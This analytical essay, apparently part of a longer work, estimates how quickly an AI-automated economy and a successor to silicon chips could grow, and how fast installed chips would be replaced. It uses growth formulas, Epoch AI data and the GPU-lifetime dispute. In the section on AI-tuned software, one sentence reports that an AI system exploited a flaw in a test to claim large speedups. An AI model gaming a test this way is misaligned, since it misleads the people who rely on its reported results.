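
x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The last term is the new equipment needed for growth at rate g. Suppose a single industry uses up 50 cents of materials and 8 cents of replacement parts for each dollar of yearly output, and requires 70 cents of equipment. The remaining 42 cents can buy new equipment, so the industry can grow at 0.42 ÷ 0.70 = 0.6 a year. With continuous reinvestment, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 14 months.

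Binder solved the equation for 398 American industries in 2017. He assumed that robots and AI replace all workers and that no other technology improves. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times, adding one complication at a time.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
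| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of replacing workers makes little difference, because a $30,000 robot working almost nonstop would do about $260,000 worth of labour a year. The assumed level of consumption makes the most difference and depends most on politics. Countries in an arms race might consume much less than Binder assumes.

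These rates apply to an economy that has already reorganized for growth, which would require construction to rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double, then another two to double again. Machinery would grow much sooner because it makes up so little of today's output. Electricity generation would be slow to grow because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment.

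The annual figure may be too cautious, since factories designed for expensive human workers would suit robots badly. Binder also calculated that the economy could double in four to eight months if producers dropped offices and driver's cabs, built cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, and went back to older methods that used more labour and less machinery. A 1947 steel mill, for example, needed more workers than a modern one but less capital per tonne. He is less confident in this result, and some of the inputs are engineering guesses by an AI model.

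The economist Robin Hanson thinks that with machine workers the economy could double much faster, every month or so. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he argues that factories can already double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, and that the slow growth of the workforce limits their growth. Binder's tables suggest that the two estimates differ because the machine-tool industry could make the machine tools it needs to double in size in about a month, but the steel, buildings and electricity it would need take longer.

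Growth by doubling also has a problem with delay. Binder illustrates it with an economy in which capital would grow at rate b if new equipment worked immediately. If equipment takes L years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = b × e^(−gL)

With b equal to 1 and no delay, the doubling time is about eight months. Equipment ten times as productive would reduce it to 25 days. With a two-year delay, the doubling time is about 20 months, and the same improvement reduces it only to seven or eight months. More productive equipment therefore speeds up growth much less when it takes a long time to arrive, as it normally does in chipmaking.

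### Energy payback as a ceiling

The energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. A panel must collect as much energy as it took to make before it has supplied enough to make another. If this energy payback time is P, the growth rate can't exceed 1/P, and the doubling time can't be shorter than P × ln 2, or about 0.69 P. The payback time for large installations of today's silicon panels is about a year, so an economy that depended on them could not double in less than about eight months.

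The limit depends heavily on design. Today's solar panels last for 25 years, and most of their material protects them from the weather. Binder worked out a system with plastic-film panels that would last one year, iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line. It would generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. Including the factories that make the system and the time needed to build them, the shortest doubling time for this design was about 16 days. Other versions ranged from roughly nine days to a month.

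Nobody has built the system these numbers describe. One catalyst in its batteries has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, but would have to last a year. Binder left molecular manufacturing out of the main calculation, though he thinks energy limits alone would not rule out doubling in several days if molecular machines did everything locally.

This ceiling wouldn't limit a new chip industry at first, because the industry could buy electricity from the existing grid. A fab that draws 60 megawatts doesn't have to wait for more solar panels to be built. The ceiling matters once the new industry, or the computers it makes, uses a large share of the world's power.

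### Chip factories in a fast economy

If the economy doubled every year, chip output could grow faster or slower than that. A small industry can outgrow the economy by drawing money and materials from the rest of it, as the AI processor industry has done. It can also grow more slowly if something it needs is hard to make.

One commenter on Binder's series thought that doubling leading-edge chip production could well be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, and that doubling it every year with current technology might be difficult. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. The commenter wasn't persuaded, because the question was whether more spending could expand such a complicated industry so quickly. Binder acknowledged that he hadn't looked at it in detail and that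 his tables might obscure the problem by counting chips within a larger sector.

His reply is reasonable for the question he was studying, whether chips would slow down the economy. A robot can run on an older chip, and another commenter noted that production of older generations would be much easier to expand than EUV production. But hardware meant to displace silicon has to compete with the best silicon chips, so it can't be made on old machines unless its design allows coarser features.

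Leading-edge chipmaking requires purer materials and more precise parts than the average industry. Its silicon must contain less than about one foreign atom in a billion. EUV machines use mirrors that only the German company Zeiss makes, polished until any bumps are smaller than an atom. More steel and robots would not produce these mirrors without the equipment and skill to polish them.

Extra money can make an expansion larger more easily than it can make it faster. Suppose Zeiss needs two years to enlarge its mirror works, ASML then needs a year to build the extra machines, and a chipmaker needs another year to install and tune them. The first extra chips would arrive four years after the decision to expand. If every firm in the chain had expanded tenfold, chip output would also grow tenfold. Two such rounds would take a new technology from 1% to 100% of the needed output in eight years,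 and a single round would be enough if investors paid for a 100-fold expansion at the start.

Robots and AI could shorten each of these steps. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could put up most factories in three to six months. He also assumes that AI could cut the production cycle of an advanced wafer from 90 days to 30. Spare machines would allow much of that speedup. If the four-year chain shrank to one year, a 100-fold expansion in two rounds would take two years. Nobody has yet shown that mirror polishing or process tuning can speed up as much as construction.

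The candidates to replace silicon would also scale up at different rates. Makers of nanotube transistors could convert existing fabs and would need few new buildings, but they would compete with silicon chipmakers for EUV machines unless the nanotubes allowed a coarser pattern. Superconducting chips have coarser features, so their makers would not compete for those machines, but production of the refrigerators that cool the chips would have to grow too. Only molecular machines that made their own tools would be independent of the existing supply chain.

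### Bottlenecks, permits and choices

Economists have a more general reason to doubt rapid doubling. In the simplest growth models, output is proportional to capital, so twice as many machines make twice as much. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that if output grows even slightly less than in proportion to capital, returns diminish and growth eventually slows. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* presents the opposite case, in which a larger economy also produces more inventions, so doubling all inputs more than doubles output.

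Growth can continue at a constant rate indefinitely only if output is exactly proportional to capital, but a new chip industry has to grow only about 100-fold. If output rose with the 0.9th power of capital, the growth rate would fall by 37% over that range. Growth from 1% to 100% would take 27% longer, or about 8.4 years instead of 6.6, so diminishing returns of this size would delay silicon's displacement but not prevent it.

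A single input that can't grow would slow growth more. The economists Jones and Tonetti describe production as a chain with weak links, in which machines that improve quickly help little if they keep doing the same limited set of tasks. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

Binder argues that production could grow a lot even if the weak link is human work. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. A new chip industry could grow even more, because it would start with a tiny share of the workforce. But the freed workers would have to learn that task. Timothy B. Lee's thought experiment about restarting fabs without their staff suggests that this could be slow, unless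 AI could teach the workers or take over the skilled part. Binder's argument also doesn't apply when the missing input is a mirror or a very pure chemical.

Raw materials seem less likely to limit growth. Mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. Oil is the exception, since cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Binder estimates that an economy that replaced fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one. A power shortage might even help a more energy-efficient successor to silicon.

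Companies may also decide not to build. Memory makers could expand faster than they do, but SK Hynix made an operating loss as recently as 2023, and South Korea's plan has worried investors who fear another downturn. Today's figures are therefore slow partly because companies are cautious about demand. Permits and local conditions add further delay, as the difference of about nine months between American and Taiwanese fabs suggests. Strong enough demand for the new hardware would reduce the caution, but it would not speed up the physical work of construction.

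Binder thinks regulation would delay rapid growth without stopping it, because an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and some government would want the profits. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That criticism is fair, because we can't infer from a maximum growth rate how much of their output people will choose to reinvest.

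Binder's reply that production could move almost anywhere is also least convincing for advanced chips. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, and China has not been able to buy an equivalent elsewhere. A few governments could therefore slow the growth in production of any new hardware that needed such machines. The reply is more convincing for self-copying machinery made from common materials.

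## How quickly the hardware already in use would be replaced

Even if every factory switched to a new kind of chip overnight, the silicon machines already sold would keep running. The fourth premise of the fast argument is that new hardware would quickly replace or far exceed this old stock. This premise is easier to satisfy in AI data centres than it sounds, because their stock more than doubles every year and so consists mostly of recent purchases.

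### How fast old chips lose their share

Suppose all producers switch from silicon to the new hardware on the same day. Total computing capacity starts at K₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, so after t years it is K₀e^(gt). Owners retire the silicon at a steady rate d, which leaves K₀e^(−dt) of it. Silicon's share is the second quantity divided by the first:

share = e^(−(g+d)t)

If capacity doubles every 10 months, its growth rate g is ln 2 ÷ (10/12) = 0.83 a year. If owners retire about 20% of the silicon a year, the retirement rate d is 0.20 and g + d is 1.03. Silicon's share of capacity then falls to 50% in ln 2 ÷ 1.03 = 0.67 years, or about 8 months, and to 10% in ln 10 ÷ 1.03 = 2.2 years. With no growth, the same declines take 3.5 and 11.5 years.

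In the growing case, owners keep most of their old chips. After 8 months, 87% of the silicon is still running, and after 2.2 years 64% is. Silicon has lost its share because so much new hardware has been added.

Current growth is slightly faster than in this example. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, world AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so it doubled in just under nine months. Epoch AI assumes AI chips typically last three to six years, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed eight years or more in October 2026, according to *Nvidia* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT.

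Growth in computing capacity could slow before any rival to silicon is ready. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Part of that growth comes from better chips, whose performance per dollar Epoch AI estimates is rising about 49% a year, and the rest comes from higher spending. If spending levelled off and chips kept improving at the same pace, installed capacity would eventually grow by about 49% a year. The table shows how many years silicon would take to lose its share at each growth rate, assuming that hardware with an average life of L years is retired at a rate of 1/L per year.

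| Yearly growth of capacity | To half, 3-year life | To half, 8-year life | To a tenth, 3-year life | To a tenth, 8-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold (current) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 1.49-fold (level spending) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| None | 2.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 18.4 |

At current growth, the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if no chip ever wore out, so it hardly matters whether chips last three years or eight. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* leaves retirements out of its estimates for this reason. If the stock weren't growing, chip lifetimes would determine how quickly it was replaced.

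Nvidia's past product generations provide a check on the formula. In Epoch AI's estimates, Volta-generation chips made up 95% of Nvidia's installed computing power in the third quarter of 2020 and 50% three quarters later. Nvidia's total was growing about 2.3-fold a year, so the formula predicts that this drop would take a little over nine months if no chips were retired. The Ampere generation's share fell from 87% in late 2022 to 47% in early 2024, which took 15 months, though the formula predicts nine. Nvidia kept selling Ampere chips well into 2023, and its total grew more slowly than usual that year. In both cases the new chips were also silicon and ran the same software, so these changes test the arithmetic but not buyers' willingness to try something unfamiliar.

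### When production switches gradually

A real industry would take time to change over. Let s be the new hardware's share of production and u its share of the stock. Each year's production has to supply both the growth and the replacements, so it equals g + d times the stock. If both kinds of hardware retire at the same rate, then:

du/dt = (g + d) × (s − u)

The new hardware's share of the stock moves towards its share of production, and moves faster when the gap between them is wider. The stock share lags the production share by about 1 ÷ (g + d) years. With 2.6-fold annual growth and six-year hardware lives, g + d is 1.12 and the lag is about 11 months. With no growth, the lag is six years. The table assumes six-year lives and that the new hardware's share of production rises steadily from zero to 100%.

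| Time for production to switch | To half, current growth | To a tenth, current growth | To half, no growth | To a tenth, no growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 14 years |
| 2 years | 1.8 years | 3.2 years | 5.2 years | 15 years |
| 5 years | 3.4 years | 5.5 years | 6.8 years | 16 years |

If production takes five years to switch to the new kind of hardware, that kind will make up half the hardware in use almost three years later than if production had switched at once, whatever the growth rate. So while the stock of hardware grows at its present pace, the old machines add only about a year to the time production takes to switch.

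Nvidia switched its own production to a new generation of chips in little more than a year. In the third quarter of 2024, its older H100 and H200 chips accounted for about 71% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. Their share fell to 21% two quarters later and 1% by the end of 2025. But Nvidia controlled both generations, and TSMC made both with closely related processes. A newcomer that had to build its own factories could not switch the industry this fast.

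### When an owner scraps a working chip

Switching off a chip saves its running cost but doesn't recover its purchase price. Scrapping a working chip therefore makes sense only when running it costs more than buying and running new hardware to do the same computation.

If electricity is a tenth of the old chip's total cost, new hardware has to be about ten times cheaper per computation to justify replacing it. Electricity's share is close to that in current data centres. The largest one known to Epoch AI, the Anthropic–Amazon site at New Carlisle, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion. Running it at full power for a year would cost $770 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The capital cost, spread over five years, is $7 billion a year, so electricity is about 10% of the $7.77 billion annual total.

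Running costs also include colocation (renting space, cooling and a power connection in somebody else's data centre). In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) estimates the cash cost of running an older A100 processor at about $0.40 an hour, roughly $0.05 for power and $0.36 for colocation. He uses the same $0.40 for an H100 that runs 6,132 hours a year and cost $40,000 in 2023, including its share of the server and network. Spread over six years, the purchase adds $1.09 to each hour. Running costs are then 27% of the total, so new hardware would have to be only 3.7 times cheaper to justify scrapping the H100.

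A company that rents data centre space saves the whole $0.40 by switching a chip off, but one that owns its data centre saves only the cost of electricity unless it can put something better in the empty rack.

New silicon chips will eventually become cheap enough to replace old ones. If a dollar buys 49% more performance each year, the cost of a computation falls 3.7-fold in 3.3 years and tenfold in 5.8. Cloud companies have kept chips longer than that. Zeoli reports that Google closed its last P100 service in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch by his count, and that Microsoft retired the V100 at eight years. He adds that chip failure was not the reason in either case.

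### When power is scarce

The bar for replacement is much lower if a site has no spare power, because every old chip uses power that a better one could use. Suppose a full site earns $1 from a batch of computing and spends 10 cents of it on electricity, and new hardware does ten times as much computing per watt. Replacing the old chips with new ones that draw the same power raises income to $10 and leaves the electricity bill unchanged. The swap pays if the hardware for those ten batches costs less than the extra $9, or 90 cents a batch. If $1 just covers the purchase and electricity for the old chips, they also cost 90 cents a batch to buy, so the new hardware wouldn't have to be any cheaper per batch.

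In general, if computing sells at price p and the new hardware does η times as much per watt, the swap pays when the hardware costs less per unit of computing than:

p × (1 − 1/η)

When η is 2, the limit is 50 cents, so the new hardware has to be 1.8 times cheaper to buy than the old hardware was, which is still far less than ten times cheaper.

The lower threshold applies only while computing stays expensive. As new hardware spreads, competition pushes p down towards the full cost of computing on it. Once p reaches that cost, the formula matches the original rule, and the new hardware must again be ten times cheaper. Scarce power would therefore speed up the early replacement of silicon more than the removal of the last old chips.

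Some sites are close to meeting this condition now. In *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, Feeley (2026) notes that an operator short of power may replace a working chip with a more efficient one.

### The dispute over how long AI chips last

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the chip's expected useful life and reports part of it each year as an expense called depreciation. Assuming a longer life lowers the yearly expense and raises the reported profit. In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash of 2008, accused large technology companies of assuming lives that are too long. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to National Law Review, he thinks two to three years is realistic. Nvidia replied that its customers use four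 to six years based on what they have observed.

The companies did lengthen their estimates in the early 2020s. The table gives the useful lives of servers and network equipment in years, based on company disclosures reported in The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings*.

| Company | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 3 | 6 | 6 |
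| Microsoft | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Oracle | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Amazon | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Amazon cut its estimate of useful life for only some of its equipment, and gave the pace of AI development as the reason. In the same month, January 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to 5.5 years, which reduced its 2025 depreciation by $2.9 billion. Feeley considers it significant that two such experienced hardware operators reached opposite conclusions.

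Some critics argue that chips have far shorter economic lives. One, quoted by Fortune (2025), puts the true figure at one or two years because Nvidia now releases new chips annually. An article in Fortune (2026) that argues against six-year lives defines a chip as obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its purchase price, operating expenses and the cost of capital. By that definition, an obsolete chip can still be worth running, because its purchase price has already been paid. Rajgopal (2026) similarly argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment paid off. Much of the dispute is therefore about profit, which doesn't directly affect when data centres retire their chips.

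The evidence about physical failure suggests that chips last a long time. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says that the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use, according to BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*. The same article attributes the claim that heavily used chips last one to three years to an unnamed Google engineer.

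A second alarming figure comes from Meta, which reported 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training an AI model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty processors and their memory caused 220 of them, or about nine a year for every hundred chips. But a restart fixes most memory errors, so most of these interruptions did not involve a dead chip. Zeoli instead counts physical replacements at Delta, an academic computing cluster in Illinois, where operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year.

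These rates are based on only six replaced chips, two of them H100s. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of the same cluster, reports that Delta's H100s had not yet entered normal service. Failure rates could also rise with age. But even if the true rate were five times the H100 figure, only 4% of chips would fail each year, so chips would wear out far more slowly than the critics assume.

Epoch AI found that companies stopped using recent chip designs to train the largest AI models a median of 3.9 years after the chips came out. The chips then move to less demanding work, such as running finished models.

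Rents followed the same pattern until recently. Zeoli reports that renting an H100 cost over $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $1.70 on a one-year contract in October 2025. By March 2026 the contract price had risen to $2.35. In October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing remained scarce. Rents are better evidence than resale prices because, as Rajgopal notes, the market for used AI chips is thin.

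A retirement rate of 12 to 15% a year, or a life of seven or eight years, fits this evidence best. But all of that evidence comes from years when computing was mostly scarce and old silicon chips competed only with better silicon chips. An A100 now rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, so a 2.5- to 4-fold fall in the price of its work would bring that price down to its running cost of $0.40 an hour. Hardware ten times cheaper than today's would push prices below the running cost once there was enough of it, and owners who rent their space would then scrap their A100s within months.

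### Software, chip designs and staff

Chips depend on compilers (which translate programs into a chip's own instructions), libraries of carefully tuned routines, tested circuit designs, and people who know how to use them. These took years to build up and are capital, just as the chips are. A new kind of hardware makes some of this capital worthless, and the amount depends on the hardware.

A processor made of nanotube transistors could accept the same instructions as a silicon one, so existing programs would run unchanged. The circuit layouts would need more work, because they depend on the size and speed of each transistor. Rod logic would be a bigger departure from silicon transistors than analogue chips, but it could in principle run existing programs too. Analogue chips are less accurate, so engineers would have to adapt AI models to tolerate noise. Thermodynamic chips would need different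 models altogether.

Google's AI processors, called TPUs, show how such costs affect sales. In the last quarter of 2025, one TPU model offered about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, yet Nvidia's three main product lines accounted for 80% of the spending that Epoch AI tracks. The comparison overstates the TPU's advantage, because Epoch AI counted what Google paid its suppliers rather than a market price, and outsiders could only rent TPUs at the time. But Epoch AI points out that real performance depends heavily on software support, which Nvidia has been building since it introduced its CUDA programming system in 2007.

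In 2026, Google and its chip partner Broadcom began selling TPUs directly to customers such as Anthropic. The computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled from the second quarter to the third, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic has said it also runs its models on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips, so a large AI company can evidently keep its software working on three platforms.

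Moving AI models to a different kind of chip is not easy. In September 2025, Anthropic reported several faults that had lowered the quality of its models' answers. It traced one to the compiler for Google's chips, which sometimes discarded the most likely next word. A month earlier, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. All these platforms use silicon transistors and exact digital arithmetic, so moving to analogue or optical hardware would probably be harder.

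For the largest buyers, the cost of new software is small. Suppose writing it takes 1,000 engineers two years, at $1 million each per year. That comes to $2 billion, about three days of the world's spending on AI chips at the rate of late 2025. If the new hardware cuts costs by a fifth, the savings cover the $2 billion after $10 billion of purchases. Companies that spend less than this would wait for others to write the software. The two-year wait is a bigger problem than the money, because customers won't order the chips until their software is ready.

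AI programmers could reduce both. Binder observed in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. If AI cut the cost of new software tenfold, the investment would pay for itself after $1 billion of purchases, and many more companies could afford to switch by themselves. The work could also start before the hardware exists, since programmers can test a compiler on a simulated chip.

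Evidence about AI that tunes software for particular chips is encouraging but mixed. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made one important routine used in training its models 23% faster, and that days of automated experiments had replaced weeks of expert work. Earlier that year the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for routines written by its own system, but then admitted that the system had exploited a flaw in the test. AI models have improved a lot since, but someone still has to verify that the new program gives the right answers. A rare compiler fault may appear only after millions of uses on real hardware.

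Better AI programmers also help the companies that already make silicon chips. If AI makes it cheap to move software off Nvidia's chips, customers can switch to another silicon chip as cheaply as to an unfamiliar device, and the silicon chip is the safer way to save money.

Trained staff would take longer to replace where the work is physical. Optical processors need technicians who can align and repair their components, and superconducting processors need people who can maintain their refrigerators. AI could guide inexperienced workers through these jobs, but there are not yet many machines for the first workers to learn on.

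### Price cuts by the incumbents

Like TSMC, Nvidia could cut its prices substantially if a rival appeared. It has recently reported gross margins of about 75%, so a processor that sells for $30,000 costs Nvidia about $7,500. Part of that $7,500 is profit for TSMC and memory makers, which could also cut their prices.

Nvidia could cut its prices to compete with a new kind of chip, but its customers would still have to pay for electricity. An H100 costs its owner $33,000, made up of $30,000 for the chip and $3,000 for five years of electricity. If Nvidia gave up its gross profit and charged $7,500, the total would be $10,500, about 3.1 times less. That would cancel out a rival's threefold advantage, but not a tenfold one, which would bring the total down to $3,300. In a data centre with no spare power, Nvidia might not be able to compete even by giving chips away, because the owner would replace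 even chips it had already paid for with ones ten times as efficient, at the right price.

Incumbents may also see no reason to cut prices for some time. A newcomer that can supply only 2% of the market takes few customers, and when computing is scarce, every chipmaker can sell all it makes. The estimated price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, although Nvidia's newer chips offered more than twice the performance per dollar. Nvidia moved its customers to the newer chips and let H100 sales shrink.

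A price war would come later, when the newcomer needs revenue to pay for its next factories. It would hurt the newcomer most if the new hardware were only a few times better, because the price cut could then remove all the profit meant to finance expansion.

The scrapping rule also determines how long silicon makers could keep competing. Once a company has paid for a fab, it can keep selling chips as long as the price covers materials, power and staff. But nobody would build another leading-edge fab at such prices. Silicon chips could stay cheap and plentiful for years after the industry stopped investing in them, but they would no longer improve. Silicon makers might instead adopt the new technology themselves. If nanotube transistors proved better, TSMC could license them and make them in its own fabs, which would speed up displacement and keep TSMC the leading chipmaker.

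### Why fast growth favours short-lived hardware

Durability is worth less when money can earn a high return elsewhere. If a machine earns $1 a year for L years and investors expect a return of r, the machine is worth:

(1 − e^(−rL)) ÷ r

At a return of 5% a year, a machine that lasts 20 years is worth 2.9 times as much as one that lasts five. In an economy that doubles every year, the return is about 70% a year, continuously compounded, and the longer-lived machine is worth only 3% more. Forethought's interview with Binder makes the same general point about infrastructure, that rapid growth favours cheap, disposable equipment.

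The effect would help makers of new kinds of computing hardware. A chip that fails after two years is worth 43% as much as one that lasts five when r is 5%, but 78% when r is 70%. Buyers in a fast-growing economy would accept a new device whose long-term ageing nobody had measured, so its makers could skip some of the reliability tests that are hard to speed up with AI. The first generation could go on sale with known defects and a short guarantee.

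Something like this already happens with AI chips because their rental prices fall quickly. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earns about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

Owners would also retire any silicon built during the boom sooner if it had a short life. Silicon bought earlier would not wear out sooner, and its owners would keep it as long as it earned more than it cost to run.

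### Cars, telephone networks and industrial controls

AI data centres are unusually easy to convert to new hardware. Their owners are few and well informed, they spend enough to pay for new software, and they run a small number of programs on huge numbers of identical chips. In most other products, the chip is a minor part of a machine that people buy for other reasons.

Cars would get new computing hardware slowly, because owners would not scrap a working car just to get a better chip. The average car on American roads was nearly 13 years old in 2025, and chipmakers such as NXP promise to supply some parts for 10 or 15 years. If owners scrap 5% of cars a year and the fleet grows by 1% a year, the stock-share formula gives 12 years before half of all cars have the new hardware and 38 years before 90% do, even if every new car has it from the first day.

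Telephone networks change slowly because the operator has to move every customer before it can switch off the old equipment. Britain's BT planned to close its traditional telephone network, which includes exchanges designed in the 1980s, at the end of 2025. It later postponed the closure to January 2027, partly to protect people whose emergency alarms depended on the old lines.

Industrial controls may last longest. The control system for San Francisco's underground trams dates from 1998 and loads its software from floppy disks, and the city expects to finish replacing it only in the 2030s. A controller in a factory or a railway has to pass safety tests along with the machine around it. Replacing a working $5 chip with a free one would save only $5 and could cost thousands of dollars in new tests and lost production.

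These sectors contain many chips but very little of the world's computing capacity. Phones and personal computers are a more serious exception. Apple rates the AI circuits in recent iPhone chips at 35 trillion operations a second, so a billion such phones would equal about 18 million H100s on paper. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the combined capacity of all the AI chips it tracks at just over 15 million H100s. Phones sit idle most of the day, so they do much less of the world's computing than their ratings suggest. People also replace them every few years, and a new phone could run existing software if its processor accepted the same instructions.
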